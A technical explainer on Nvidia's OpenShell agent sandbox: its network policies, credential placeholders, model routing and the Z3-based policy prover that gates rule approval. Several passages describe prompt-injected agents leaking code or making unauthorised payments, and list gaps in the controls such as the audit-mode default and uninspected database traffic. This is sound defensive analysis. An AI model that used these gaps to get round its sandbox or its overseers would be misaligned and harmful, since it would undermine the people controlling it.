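An agent in a new OpenShell sandbox has no network access. The policy must list each destination the agent may contact and the programs that may contact it. It can also limit what those programs do there, for example by letting them read from a service but not write to it. The supervisor checks every outbound request against these rules. The rules cover a request's destination and form, but not the agent's purpose in making it.

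### The path of a request

Suppose an agent runs `curl`, a command-line program that fetches web addresses, to read something from GitHub's API (the interface that other programs use to work with GitHub). `curl` must translate the name `api.github.com` into a numeric address and then open a connection to it. Both steps require system calls, which seccomp can either block or pause and hand to another program. According to Nvidia's architecture page, OpenShell uses the second option to intercept every name lookup and connection attempt. The broker then forwards them to the supervisor.

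The supervisor therefore acts as a proxy for all the agent's traffic. A program in the sandbox can't bypass it by ignoring its proxy settings, as it might on an ordinary company network. The broker intercepts the call anyway, and the compute driver has closed every other path out of the sandbox. On Kubernetes, the driver's block works only if the cluster has a network plug-in that enforces traffic rules, and Nvidia tells operators to check that theirs does.

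In 0.1.x, a web request goes through these steps:

1. The broker identifies the program that is opening the connection, and OpenShell checks that its file has not changed.
2. The supervisor looks for a policy entry that lists this program together with this host and port. If it finds none, it refuses the connection.
3. The supervisor looks up the host's numeric address and refuses internal addresses that the developer has not declared.
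4. The supervisor decrypts the traffic.
5. If the entry contains rules about requests, the supervisor compares the request with them.
6. The supervisor adds any credential that the policy permits and sends the request on.

### Which programs may connect

Every network entry must list programs by their file paths. The broker uses the kernel's records of running processes to identify which program opened a connection, and OpenShell ignores any path that appears only on a command line.

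OpenShell also computes a SHA-256 hash of the program's file, a long number that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash when it first sees the program and refuses the connection if a later hash differs, or if the evidence is missing or contradictory. Security engineers call relying on the first hash "trust on first use". A matching hash shows that the program hasn't changed since then, but not that it was genuine to begin with. A developer who deliberately replaces a listed program has to restart the sandbox's runtime so that OpenShell can store a new hash.

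A connection also passes the check if the policy lists a program that started the one making the request, directly or through others. If the policy lists Claude Code for a destination, `curl` and any script that Claude Code starts can use that destination too. Listing an interpreter such as Python lets every Python script use the destination, because they all run as the same program. The check is therefore most useful when a policy reserves a destination for a single-purpose tool, such as GitHub's command-line program `gh`. Program paths may contain wildcards, but Nvidia warns that a very broad one like `/**` defeats the purpose of listing programs.

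### Internal addresses and encrypted connections

A domain name that looks external can resolve to an internal address, either by mistake or because its owner deliberately pointed it there. This is dangerous on cloud computers, where a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 gives programs information about the machine and often credentials. Companies also use private addresses for databases they never meant to expose.

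The supervisor normally looks up hostnames itself so it can check the address before connecting. In 0.1.x, a developer can allow connections to an internal server at a private address by listing the server's exact name in the policy. A wildcard such as `*.example.com` allows this only if the policy also lists the permitted addresses. The supervisor always blocks the addresses a computer uses for itself and the range that contains the metadata service, and a policy that permits either does not load.

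Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, which hides everything except the destination from a proxy in the middle. To read this traffic, OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox. A certificate authority issues the certificates that identify websites, and programs accept certificates only from authorities they trust. OpenShell adds its own authority to the trusted list of common tools when the sandbox starts, so `curl` accepts the supervisor's certificate in place of GitHub's. The supervisor can then decrypt the request, check it and pass it on.

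In the preview, OpenShell decrypted traffic only if the rule had an inspection setting and otherwise let the data through unread, according to Nvidia's spring guide *Customize Sandbox Policies*. Version 0.1.x also decrypts web traffic under rules without that setting and checks that the host named in the request matches the connection's destination. Developers can turn decryption off with `tls: skip`, which they need for services that require a client certificate, but OpenShell then cannot check individual requests or insert credentials.

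### Reading from GitHub without writing to it

Nvidia's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, a tutorial for version 0.1.x, demonstrates the checks without an agent. The user opens a sandbox that has no network rules and uses `curl` to request `https://api.github.com/zen`. The proxy returns a 403 (forbidden) error. The sandbox's log shows which program tried to connect, its destination, and why OpenShell refused.

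From a second terminal outside the sandbox, the user then adds a rule. In the policy file, it amounts to this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  github_reads:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
```

Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The line `protocol: rest` makes OpenShell inspect individual web requests. Each request begins with a method, such as GET to retrieve something or POST to submit something. `access: read-only` permits GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS, and `enforcement: enforce` blocks requests that use any other method.

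The rule takes effect without a restart. The user repeats the original command, which sends a GET, and this time GitHub's aphorism appears. She then tries to create an issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests:

`curl -s -X POST https://api.github.com/repos/octocat/hello-world/issues -d '{"title":"Test"}'`

The supervisor allows the connection because `curl` may contact this host, but then finds a POST request inside it. It returns a 403 with a short message that names the rule, and GitHub never receives the request. The log entry includes the method and the full address, so a developer can see what the agent attempted.

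If she deletes the last three lines of the rule, leaving only the host and port, OpenShell lets the same POST through. GitHub would still reject it because the command includes no login. By default, OpenShell 0.1.x doesn't allow a rule this loose to be combined with a credential that OpenShell manages. This is a sensible precaution, since most harmful writes need a login.

| Attempt | Read-only rule, `enforce` | Read-only rule, `audit` | Host and port only |
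|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` sends a GET to the API | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `curl` sends a POST to the API | Refused with a 403 | Passes, and the log shows a violation | Passes |
| An unlisted program contacts the API | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `curl` contacts an unlisted host | Refused | Refused | Refused |

### Connection-level and request-level rules

A connection-level rule lists only programs, hosts and ports, and determines whether a program may contact a service. A request-level rule also covers what the program does once connected. The supervisor applies it to each request separately because one connection can carry many requests.

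Developers can use a preset for request-level rules or write detailed ones. According to the spring version of Nvidia's policy schema, the `read-write` preset adds POST, PUT and PATCH to the reading methods but leaves out DELETE, while `full` permits everything. A detailed rule names a method and a path, and can also require particular values in the query, the part of a web address after the question mark. Developers can also add deny rules, which override anything the other rules allow. These are useful for blocking one dangerous part of a service that the agent otherwise needs.

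In a path pattern, one star matches exactly one part between slashes, and two stars match any number of parts. Nvidia's GitHub example uses `/repos/*/issues`, but by Nvidia's own definition this does not match the address in the tutorial, which has both an owner (`octocat`) and a project (`hello-world`) in the middle. The pattern should be `/repos/*/*/issues`. Someone soon notices such a mistake in an allow rule because it blocks something the agent needs, but a deny rule with the same mistake blocks nothing and produces no error message. In the spring schema, a deny rule for GitHub code reviews is also one star short.

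The `protocol` setting determines what OpenShell can inspect. The options below come from a newer version of Nvidia's schema, but the details of REST, GraphQL and WebSocket rules come from the spring version.

| Setting | Kind of traffic | What the rules can match |
|---|---|---|
| `rest` | Ordinary web APIs | Method, path and query values |
| `graphql` | APIs that accept queries in the GraphQL language | Type of operation, its name and its top-level fields |
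| `websocket` | Connections that stay open for messages in both directions | The opening request and the agent's text messages |
| `mcp` | Tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Individual MCP requests sent over the web |
| `json-rpc` | Other services that accept named commands | The name of the command |
| `tcp` | Databases and other services that are not web-based | Nothing beyond the program, host and port |

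GraphQL and MCP need their own settings because their services usually receive every request at a single address, with the command in the body. A rule based on methods and paths therefore cannot distinguish reading a record from deleting it. A GraphQL rule can permit queries, which read data, and block mutations, which change it. Some GraphQL programs send only a reference to a query stored by the service. OpenShell cannot inspect such a query, so it blocks the request unless the developer has registered the query as trusted. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* product page, the supervisor can also allow a read and block a write through the same MCP service.

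Databases are the largest gap in the list. In the spring, Nvidia acknowledged that OpenShell did not fully parse SQL, the language most databases use, and for 0.1.x it recommends the `tcp` setting, which does not inspect traffic. An agent that may contact a database can therefore send a command to delete a table as well as one to read it, and the database account's permissions have to prevent the deletion.

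Even for ordinary web APIs, the read-only preset relies on the convention that GET requests change nothing. Most services follow it, but nothing forces them to, and some harmless operations use POST. For instance, when the version-control program git downloads a project over the web, it sends a POST to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, so a developer who wants to allow downloads needs an extra rule for that path. Nvidia recommends the `rest` setting for services "where intent is encoded in method and path", and developers have to find out for themselves which services qualify.

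### Audit and enforce modes

Request-level rules block nothing by default. If a developer leaves out the `enforcement` line, OpenShell uses audit mode, which logs each violation and lets the request through. Nvidia's *Security Best Practices* gives audit as the default in both its spring preview and 0.1.x versions. The latest version listed in Nvidia's *Tutorials* is 0.1.8.

OpenShell therefore denies destinations by default, but not what an agent does at a permitted destination. In audit mode, an agent can delete data through an API even when the rules for that API forbid deletion, and the developer finds out afterwards. Connection-level checks block disallowed connections in both modes.

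Nvidia made audit mode the default because few developers can predict every request an agent will make, and a rule that blocks too much interrupts the work. It advises developers to start in audit mode, study the log, and switch to `enforce` once the rules match what the agent needs. Audit mode is good for developing a policy on a test account, but it is a poor default for a security tool, because a developer who forgets to switch has a `read-only` policy that permits writing.

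An example in Nvidia's spring schema contains two read-only rules, one for GitHub's API and one for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. Only the GitHub rule includes `enforcement: enforce`. Under the default that Nvidia documented, OpenShell would have logged an attempt to publish a package to npm but not blocked it.

OpenShell logs policy events at the information level, however serious they are, so a developer who filters the log for warnings will not see them. Anyone who gives an agent access to a real account should set `enforcement: enforce` explicitly.

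### Permitted requests that do harm

Suppose a developer lets her coding agent create issues on GitHub, and a planted instruction tells it to paste confidential code into an issue on a public project. The program, host and method all match the policy. If the path pattern also covers that project, the request passes, because it has the same form as a bug report. A narrower path pattern would stop this leak, but the agent could still post something false or damaging in a project where it is allowed to write.

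In its security guide, Nvidia calls each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path". Read-only rules reduce the risk but do not remove it, because the agent still chooses some of the text in every request.

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, made a similar criticism of sandboxes in the month that Nvidia launched OpenShell. In one example, an agent may spend at most $100 per transaction but asks a payment service to charge $500. The sandbox allows the agent to contact the service, so the charge goes through. Uchibeke concludes that sandboxes, including NemoClaw, cannot enforce business rules such as spending limits and lists of approved recipients.

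Uchibeke did not test OpenShell, but the example holds for its built-in rules even in later versions. Payment services usually expect the amount in the body of a POST request, but REST rules match only the method, path and query. GraphQL rules match the names of fields and operations, not the values an agent puts into them. With these rules, a developer could block or allow all charges but could not set a limit of $100.

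Uchibeke's paper proposes the Open Agent Passport, a check before each tool call. The harness pauses the call while a policy engine compares details such as the amount and recipient with limits in a signed file. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds. In a public contest, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts when the limits were loose and in none of 879 attempts when the limits were strict.

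The second figure comes from the strict policy, which according to the paper granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, so no transfer could have passed whatever the attackers wrote. The contest shows that persuading the model does not change the engine's decision, but not how well such limits work for an agent that has to make some payments. The paper discloses that Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

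The Passport runs as part of the harness and relies on the harness being uncompromised, whereas Nvidia designed OpenShell for cases where the harness has been compromised. Like OpenShell's built-in rules, the Passport checks each call separately, so several small payments could add up to a total that nobody would have approved. Uchibeke presents the two approaches as complementary and recommends using both for agents that handle money, data or code.

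### Adding checks on content

OpenShell now lets a company connect a separate service for such checks, to examine what an agent sends, as Nvidia's *Supervisor Middleware* explains. The supervisor calls this service after the policy has allowed a request and before inserting any credentials, so the service never receives them. The service can allow the request, refuse it or change it, for example by removing a password from the text. It can also examine replies before the agent receives them. If the service fails, OpenShell blocks the affected traffic by default.

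A company could enforce Uchibeke's $100 limit with a middleware service. This would be harder to get around than a check in the harness, because the supervisor calls the service from outside the sandbox. It would also take more work. The service receives a web request instead of a labelled tool call, so its programmers have to know how each payment provider writes an amount. Nvidia supplies an example that filters content, but the company has to write its own business rules and update the service as OpenShell changes. Nvidia says the interface is still evolving and plans to remove an older form of it in version 0.2.0.

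Middleware cannot examine connections that use `tls: skip`, uninspected database traffic, the bodies of compressed replies, or messages that an outside service sends over a WebSocket. The last two matter for prompt injection because they can contain planted instructions.

OpenShell's second extension point, described in Nvidia's *Gateway Interceptors*, lets outside services check changes to OpenShell itself. In Nvidia's example, an interceptor applies a signed policy to every new sandbox and rejects attempts to weaken it. This would stop a developer from loosening a company's rules, but interceptors do not examine the agent's own requests.

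Other companies sell or give away the missing layer. Microsoft's *Integrating with NVIDIA OpenShell* suggests running the company's Agent Governance Toolkit inside or beside a sandbox. It describes OpenShell as "the walls" and the toolkit as "the brain" that handles identity, trust and policy decisions. The comparison is unfair to OpenShell, which makes a policy decision about every connection, and Microsoft has its own software to promote. But Microsoft agrees with Uchibeke that someone has to add the organisation's own rules to the isolation.

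Even a good content check compares a request with rules written in advance. It can stop a $500 charge or a message containing a password. But if a planted instruction leads the agent to pay an approved supplier $80 for something nobody ordered, the payment goes through because the amount and the recipient are both within the rules.

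## How OpenShell handles credentials and calls to models

An agent in OpenShell holds a meaningless placeholder instead of the real access key. The supervisor substitutes the real key only when a request goes to a service that the key is for. Calls to language models now work the same way. In March, Nvidia promised a "privacy router" for these calls that would keep sensitive material on local models, but the router it documented sent every request to one model that the operator had chosen.

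### Provider records and profiles

Programs often read their keys from environment variables, named pieces of text that a program receives when it starts. GitHub's `gh`, for instance, looks for its key in `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Any command the agent runs can normally read the same variable, so a planted instruction could make the agent print the key or post it somewhere.

OpenShell keeps the key in a provider record on the gateway instead. A developer can create one from a key on her own computer:

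`openshell provider create --name work-github --type github --credential GITHUB_TOKEN`

The record holds one account's key, and the type, here `github`, selects the provider profile. In May, according to Nvidia's *Providers v2*, the built-in GitHub profile allowed `gh` and git to read and write through GitHub's API but only to read from its main website. Attaching the provider to a sandbox added these rules to the network policy, so the developer did not have to write them. An administrator still had to switch this feature on in September. Nvidia's walkthrough for version 0.1.2 uses the feature without switching it on, so it is probably now on by default.

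### One call from placeholder to service

Take an agent that uses `gh` to open an issue on GitHub. The steps below follow the September 2026 version of Nvidia's *Providers*, published shortly before 0.1.0:

1. OpenShell starts the agent with a placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN`.
2. `gh` reads the variable and puts the placeholder in the request's authorisation header, the line where GitHub expects a key.
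3. The supervisor checks the program and the destination against the network policy.
4. The supervisor checks that the GitHub provider covers the request's host, port and path.
5. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.
6. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid key and creates the issue.

The supervisor sends the key only if both the network policy and the provider's profile allow the request. For example, the policy might also let the agent upload files to `uploads.example.com`. But if a request to that site contains the GitHub placeholder, the supervisor refuses it with a 403 error because the GitHub profile does not list the site. OpenShell logs the refusal without recording the key or the placeholder.

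The preview lacked this safeguard in May, when Nvidia's roadmap said that a profile's addresses did not yet restrict which requests could receive a real key. The supervisor would therefore have inserted the GitHub key into a request to any permitted site whose traffic it could read, so the key could have reached the wrong recipient even though the placeholder hid it from the agent. Nvidia's overview for 0.1.x confirms that OpenShell now replaces placeholders only in requests to addresses the profile authorises.

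A profile that lists too many addresses weakens the safeguard. Under the September rules, every fixed key in a profile can go to every address in it. The 0.1.2 walkthrough gives an agent access to GitHub's file server by adding the server to the profile for a local model. This is harmless because that profile contains no keys. A developer who did the same with her OpenAI profile would also allow her OpenAI key to be sent to GitHub's server. Putting an unrelated destination in the sandbox's own policy is safer.

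The supervisor replaces placeholders in headers and web addresses, but not in cookies. If the developer turns on extra settings, it also replaces them in supported request bodies and WebSocket text messages. Programs that call Amazon's cloud services normally use the secret key to calculate a signature for each request. A signature calculated with a placeholder would be invalid, so the supervisor signs the request again with the real key. Some programs also check a key's format before they send anything. Slack's programming library, for example, expects a bot's key to begin with `xoxb-`, so it can reject a placeholder before any request reaches the supervisor.

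### What hiding the key protects

Nvidia's claim that a compromised agent cannot leak credentials is now close to true for keys in provider records. An agent that obeys an instruction to print its keys prints placeholders, which are useless outside the sandbox. A malicious skill that collects environment variables gets the same placeholders. According to Nvidia's product page, the real keys stay outside the agent's workload.

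Other secrets, such as a password in a project file, do not get this protection. The supervisor also leaves replies unchanged, so if a service sends back a newly created key, the agent receives it.

Hiding a key does not limit what the agent can do with it. GitHub will accept a harmful request because the key is genuine, and an agent with a key for a paid model can run up a large bill. Network rules prevent some of this, but a key with few permissions is a more dependable limit. One of Nvidia's examples for Amazon's cloud uses temporary keys for a role named `SandboxS3Writer`. Amazon enforces the role's permissions, whatever the agent requests.

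Nvidia goes further in the introduction to its October walkthrough, telling users never to connect personal or production accounts, only test accounts with minimal permissions. This advice is sensible for an experiment, but a company that wants an agent to do real work can't follow it for long.

### Changing and withdrawing keys

Companies replace keys on a schedule, and immediately if they suspect a leak. The command `openshell provider update` replaces a stored key. For some services, including Google's and Amazon's, the gateway can also obtain short-lived keys. It stores the long-lived secret used to obtain them separately, and the agent doesn't receive even a placeholder for that secret. In a log from Nvidia's May documentation, the gateway had obtained a one-hour key for a Microsoft email account and was scheduled to renew it ten minutes before it expired. The supervisor rejects a placeholder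 if its key has expired.

Nvidia's descriptions of 0.1.x disagree about whether a running agent can use a changed key. The overview says that key changes take effect at runtime and that only new environment variables require a new process. The 0.1.2 walkthrough says that a running process keeps the placeholder it started with, so the developer must restart the agent to use a changed key. Restarting is therefore the safe choice. It may be needed because the old placeholder still stands for the old key, but Nvidia does not say so.

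To withdraw access, a developer detaches the provider from the sandbox. The May version of Nvidia's *Providers* describes the preview's original system, in which she could not even add a provider to a running sandbox. In version 0.1.2, she can attach and detach providers while the agent works. After she detaches one, the agent's process keeps its environment variable, but this contains only a placeholder that the supervisor should no longer replace. A real key in the same variable would keep working until someone cancelled it at GitHub.

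Detaching a provider does not cancel its key, which other sandboxes may still use. After a suspected leak, the developer should also cancel the key with the service that issued it. According to Nvidia's *Credential Rotation*, NemoClaw users can normally change a model key without rebuilding the sandbox, but changing a messaging app's key requires a rebuild because NemoClaw applies messaging settings when the sandbox image starts.

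### The privacy router as promised

Each call an agent makes to its model includes the agent's accumulated context, so if the model runs on another company's servers, any confidential documents the agent has read go there too.

In its March launch post, Nvidia said that OpenShell's privacy router "keeps sensitive context on-device with local open models". The router would follow the owner's policy on cost and privacy rather than the agent's preferences, and would use frontier models (the strongest available, usually reached through a paid service) only when that policy allowed. Nvidia listed the router among the pieces it was "delivering today".

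According to Nvidia's *About Inference Routing*, which was online the day after the announcement, every sandbox on a gateway used the same provider and model. The router therefore did not choose where to send each request, although most readers would expect it to examine each one, keep the sensitive ones on the local machine and send the rest to Claude or GPT.

### What inference.local did

The router worked through an address called `inference.local` that existed only inside sandboxes. ("Inference" is the technical word for running a model to get an answer.) An operator chose the model with one command, here from Nvidia's *Configure Inference Routing*:

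`openshell inference set --provider nvidia-prod --model nvidia/nemotron-3-nano-30b-a3b`

When the agent sent a request to `inference.local`, the router removed any key the agent had supplied and all headers except a few approved ones. It then changed the model name to the one the operator had set, added the real key and forwarded the request. The sample code in Nvidia's *Inference Routing*, from the spring, sets the model to "anything" and the key to "unused", and the call still works. If the operator switched models, running sandboxes began using the new one within about five seconds.

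This gave the operator firm control over which model the agent used, but it kept prompts private only if the chosen model ran locally. In the command above, `nvidia-prod` is Nvidia's name for a provider that connects to Nvidia's hosted service, so the prompts would have left the user's computer. Ubuntu's *Use inference snaps in OpenShell* shows a more private setup, where `inference.local` connects to a model the user has installed through Ubuntu's package system.

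The router also had no control over calls that the agent made directly to Anthropic or OpenAI; only the network policy applied to those. An operator could keep every prompt local by choosing a local model and blocking all other model services. If she allowed both the router and direct calls, the agent or its harness would choose between them, which Nvidia had said the router would prevent.

In *Improvements to inference routing*, a proposal on the project's discussion page, pimlock suggested that OpenShell could in future send prompts with sensitive data to a local model and allow others to go to an outside provider. Nvidia had advertised a similar feature in March, but OpenShell would first have to support several providers at once, which Nvidia's May roadmap listed as unfinished. There is no sign that any later version sorts prompts by sensitivity.

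According to pimlock, `inference.local` was originally meant to serve a local model, and outside models came later for users who could not run one, for example because they had no graphics processor. In the same post, pimlock mentions a security weakness, which was that calls to `inference.local` skipped the policy engine and the check on which program was calling, and all sandboxes had to have the same access.

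### How model calls work in 0.1.x

In June, Nvidia's overview listed "inference" as one of OpenShell's four protection layers, beside files, network and processes. By November, "provider credentials" had replaced it, and the table of risks no longer included "privacy routing". Nvidia explained in a change note of 19 October that it had rewritten its local-model walkthrough for OpenShell 0.1.0, and that in the new version "custom provider profiles replace managed inference routing".

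An agent now calls a model's address directly, as it would any other service. In the walkthrough, the developer runs a model on her own machine and writes a profile listing the machine's address, the port and the programs that may call the model. The profile contains no key because the local model doesn't need one. For a hosted model, the profile would list the hosting company's address, and the supervisor would insert the key as it does for GitHub.

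| | Privacy router as announced | `inference.local`, spring 2026 | Provider profiles, 0.1.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts prompts by sensitivity | Yes | No | No |
| How the operator controls the destination | A policy on cost and privacy | One setting for all sandboxes on the gateway | Separate permissions for each sandbox |
| Control over the model name | The router chooses | The router inserts the operator's choice | The agent or its harness chooses, unless the service or middleware limits it |
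| Checks which program is calling | Not specified | No | Yes |

For most operators this is an improvement. One sandbox can use a local model while another uses Claude, and a script that the profile does not cover cannot use either. However, the operator loses central control of the model name. The name is usually in the body of the request, which OpenShell's ordinary web rules cannot check, so an agent with a key for a hosted service can probably choose any model the account allows, including the most expensive.

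`inference.local` is still used in places. Version 0.1.2 of the documentation has a page on inference, and Nvidia's NemoClaw documentation says that new set-ups with local models from Ollama or llama.cpp use attached providers. It says that some hosted models under the "Personal" policy tier, and older unchanged set-ups, still use the shared address.

An operator can now keep confidential prompts on her own machine by attaching only a local model and permitting no outside destinations. This is stricter than the router Nvidia promised and does not depend on software recognising which prompts are sensitive, but it rules out frontier models. If she also attaches a hosted model, OpenShell does not stop the agent from sending it a confidential document. She could add a middleware service that refuses such prompts, but the agent or its harness would then have to redirect the work to the local model.

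## How policies are verified and changed while an agent runs

When OpenShell blocks a request, the agent can propose a narrow new rule that would allow it. A person then approves or rejects the rule from outside the sandbox. If the rule is approved, the running sandbox loads the new policy without a restart. OpenShell can also approve some proposals automatically, after a program called the policy prover has checked which permissions they would add. This process applies only to network rules, not to the fixed file limits.

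### From a blocked request to a new rule

An agent can propose rules through a feature called policy advisor. According to Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor*, a guide to the May 2026 preview, the feature was off by default. Turning it on placed an instruction file for the agent in the sandbox and opened a local address, `policy.local`, where the agent could submit proposals.

In May, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, published the log of a complete run. (zredlined is the GitHub name of Alexander Watson, who wrote the prover.) Codex had to upload a text file to a project on GitHub, from a sandbox that could read from GitHub's API but not write to it. The run went as follows:

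1. The agent used `curl` to send the file in a PUT request. The supervisor refused the request, logged the refusal and returned a 403 error.
2. The agent proposed a rule that would let `curl` send a PUT request to that one file's address.
3. The gateway ran the prover, which found that the rule would give `curl` new access to a service for which the sandbox had a key. The gateway therefore held the proposal for review.
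4. The reviewer approved the rule. In this run, the reviewer was a script.
5. The sandbox loaded the new policy, the agent tried again, and the file arrived.

The second attempt succeeded 14 seconds after the first failed. A person would probably have taken longer than the script. The agent makes no model calls while it waits on an open connection, so a slow reviewer delays the job but does not add to the model bill.

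The 403 error makes good proposals possible, because it lists the program, host, method and path that OpenShell refused. The agent can copy these into its proposal instead of guessing. A reviewer who finds a proposal too broad can reject it with a reason:

`openshell rule reject my-sandbox --chunk-id <id> --reason "Scope this to docs/ paths only."`

The agent receives the reason and can submit a narrower rule.

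OpenShell also drafts rules itself by grouping the refusals in its log by program, host and port. This helps with programs that aren't set up to use policy advisor, but the drafts can be broader because they open the whole host and port when the log has no details of individual requests. In the May version, neither kind of proposal could open a company's internal addresses, which a developer still had to list by hand.

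### How a running sandbox receives the change

The gateway stores every change to a sandbox's policy as a new numbered version. In the April 2026 design, described in OpenShell's *Policy Language*, the sandbox checked for a newer version every ten seconds. It built the complete new rule engine before replacing the old one. If the new policy contained an error, the old policy stayed in force and the gateway recorded the failure. Developers could list the versions and print any of them to help explain why an agent had access to a service.

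The May log probably shows the same ten-second cycle, because the sandbox loaded new policies at intervals of almost exactly 10 and 30 seconds. According to zredlined, an automatic approval takes about one second, but the agent may have to wait several more seconds before it can use the rule.

An approved rule becomes part of the sandbox's policy. Proposals have no field for an expiry date, so the rule lasts until someone revokes it, replaces the policy or deletes the sandbox. This suits a short job, but in a sandbox that runs for weeks, a rule approved for a five-minute task stays in force long after the task is finished. Revoking a rule may not take full effect immediately. When the policy changes, OpenShell closes the web connections it inspects, so the next request has to pass the new rules, but an uninspected connection, such as one to a database, continues under the old rules until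 it ends.

An administrator can also set one policy for every sandbox on a gateway. While that policy is in force, nobody can approve a rule for a single sandbox.

### What the policy prover does

The policy prover works out what the rules allow together. A reviewer can easily judge a rule that allows one PUT request to one address, but the combined effect of 30 rules is much harder to see, especially when some come from provider profiles and do not appear in the developer's policy file.

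The prover uses Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver that Microsoft developed. An SMT solver searches for any case that satisfies a set of logical conditions. For example, if x must be a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver finds x = 4 and reports that the conditions are satisfiable. If x must instead be greater than 4 and less than 5, no such whole number exists, and the solver reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable result is useful for security because it covers every request that the conditions can describe, whereas testing a thousand requests covers only those thousand.

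For the first version in OpenShell's own programming language, zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, turned three kinds of information into conditions:

- **The policy**, which determines which programs may contact which hosts, and whether the supervisor inspects their requests.
- **The credentials**, which determine where the agent can act as a logged-in user.
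- **A registry of programs**, which lists what each one can do. Git, for instance, can upload code as well as download it.

A developer could then run `openshell policy prove` to check whether data could leave the sandbox, for example through a connection that the supervisor did not inspect. The command also checked whether the agent could write to a service that the policy described as read-only.

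### Two harmless rules that allow a write together

Suppose a company keeps its code on a server called `code.example.com`. A sandbox has a key for the server and a rule that lets `curl` read from it. The agent proposes a second rule that lets git connect to the same server to download code. This rule lists only the host and port.

Each rule looks harmless. Under the first, the supervisor blocks anything `curl` tries to write. The second would be safe in a sandbox without a key, because the server refuses uploads from anyone who has not logged in. In simplified form, the prover has Z3 search for a program and a host that meet four conditions:

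```
exists program p, host h:
  reaches(p, h)  AND  can_write(p)
  AND  key_covers(h)  AND  NOT inspected(p, h)
```

| Sandbox | Program | Which condition fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule and the key | `curl` | The supervisor inspects its requests | No case exists |
| Second rule, no key | git | No key covers the server | No case exists |
| Both rules and the key | git | None | Git may be able to upload code |

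By the definitions zredlined published in May, the prover would report two findings for the proposal, roughly like this:

```
l7_bypass_credentialed: code.example.com:443 via git-remote-https
credential_reach_expansion: code.example.com:443 via git-remote-https
```

`git-remote-https` is the part of git that contacts web servers. The first finding means that a program whose traffic the supervisor cannot inspect would reach a host that a key covers. The second means that the program could not previously reach that host with a key.

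The result is a warning and doesn't prove that an upload would succeed. The May prover checked whether a key existed but not what it permitted, so it would report the same findings for a read-only key. A reviewer would lose some time to a false alarm like this, but missing a real upload could damage the company's code. By default, OpenShell 0.1.x would also reject the combination of the second rule and a key it manages.

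### How findings control automatic approval

In zredlined's May design, the gateway ran the prover on the policy with and without the proposed change and kept only the new findings. If there were any, the proposal went to a person. If there were none, and someone had switched the sandbox or the whole gateway to automatic mode, the gateway approved the proposal itself.

| Finding | What the change would add |
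|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | Access to the address range that cloud metadata services use |
| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | Access by an uninspectable program to a host that a key covers |
| `credential_reach_expansion` | A program's first access to a host and port that a key covers |
| `capability_expansion` | A new method, such as PUT, for a program that already had such access |

Manual approval was the default. While reviewing the change, johntmyers noticed that OpenShell accepted misspelled settings such as "autom" and silently treated them as manual. This failed safely but would have confused administrators, so zredlined changed OpenShell to reject such values.

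The May run also included an automatic approval. Before uploading its file, the agent requested access to another host to get a public description of GitHub's API. The sandbox had no key for that host, so the prover found nothing to flag and the gateway approved the rule without a reviewer.

Approving that request was reasonable, but the test behind it is too weak for a sandbox that holds confidential files. Three of the four findings concern keys, and the other concerns metadata services. None covers whether data can leave, which was the first question from April. So in automatic mode, the gateway could open a new outside destination without anyone reviewing it, as long as no key was involved.

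A fixed upper limit would close this gap. In June, zredlined, in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, proposed that a company's security team write a maximum policy, and that the prover look for anything a proposed policy allows beyond it:

```
exists action x:
  candidate_allows(x) AND NOT maximum_allows(x)
```

An action is a combination of program, host, port, method, path and similar details. Suppose the maximum lets a program read single issues under `/repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/*`. A proposal to read issue 123 stays within the maximum, so Z3 finds no action that the proposal allows and the maximum forbids. A proposal to read everything under `/repos/NVIDIA/**` exceeds the maximum, so Z3 returns an example of a forbidden request. The reviewer sees this example instead of just a refusal, and the agent can use it to write a narrower proposal.

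A proposal can stay within the maximum and still allow more than the job requires, so zredlined also suggested comparing each new rule with the request that OpenShell had refused. If the agent had tried to read one issue, a rule for that issue would qualify for automatic approval, while a rule that covered the whole project or added POST would go to a person.

In *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, zredlined (2026) reported the same month that the trial version worked for ordinary web requests, WebSockets and plain connections. It did not yet cover deny rules, query values, GraphQL, MCP or ranges of numeric addresses. If a policy used any of these, the prover returned "unsupported" and did not approve the change. This is the right default, although it would send a reviewer many proposals from agents that rely on MCP tools.

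Nvidia's own descriptions have since focused on the maximum. In October, Nvidia described the prover as checking whether permissions stay within a maximum that the organisation defines. Nvidia says on the current product page that the check includes access from provider profiles, and that a concrete action follows whenever a policy exceeds the maximum. Neither description includes the four findings from May, so an administrator who wants automatic approval in 0.1.x should first find out which test the gateway applies.

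### What a proof covers

A successful proof means no action in the prover's model breaks the stated limit. The model covers programs, destinations and credentials. It leaves out the wider deployment, components on the host computer and the state of the running system, as zredlined wrote in *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*.

The proof also depends on the registry, which in April described nine programs and one service, GitHub. If an entry omits something a program can do, Z3 cannot take it into account, and the prover may find no problem with an unsafe policy. The prover may also flag a careful git rule that needs no review, because the May version counted git among the programs that the supervisor cannot inspect, even though a path rule can limit git to downloads over the web.

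The prover also doesn't check the code that enforces the policy. In the April design, the sandbox evaluated its rules in a language called Rego, while the prover used a separate model of the same rules. If the two interpreted a path pattern differently, a proof that held for the model could fail in the sandbox.

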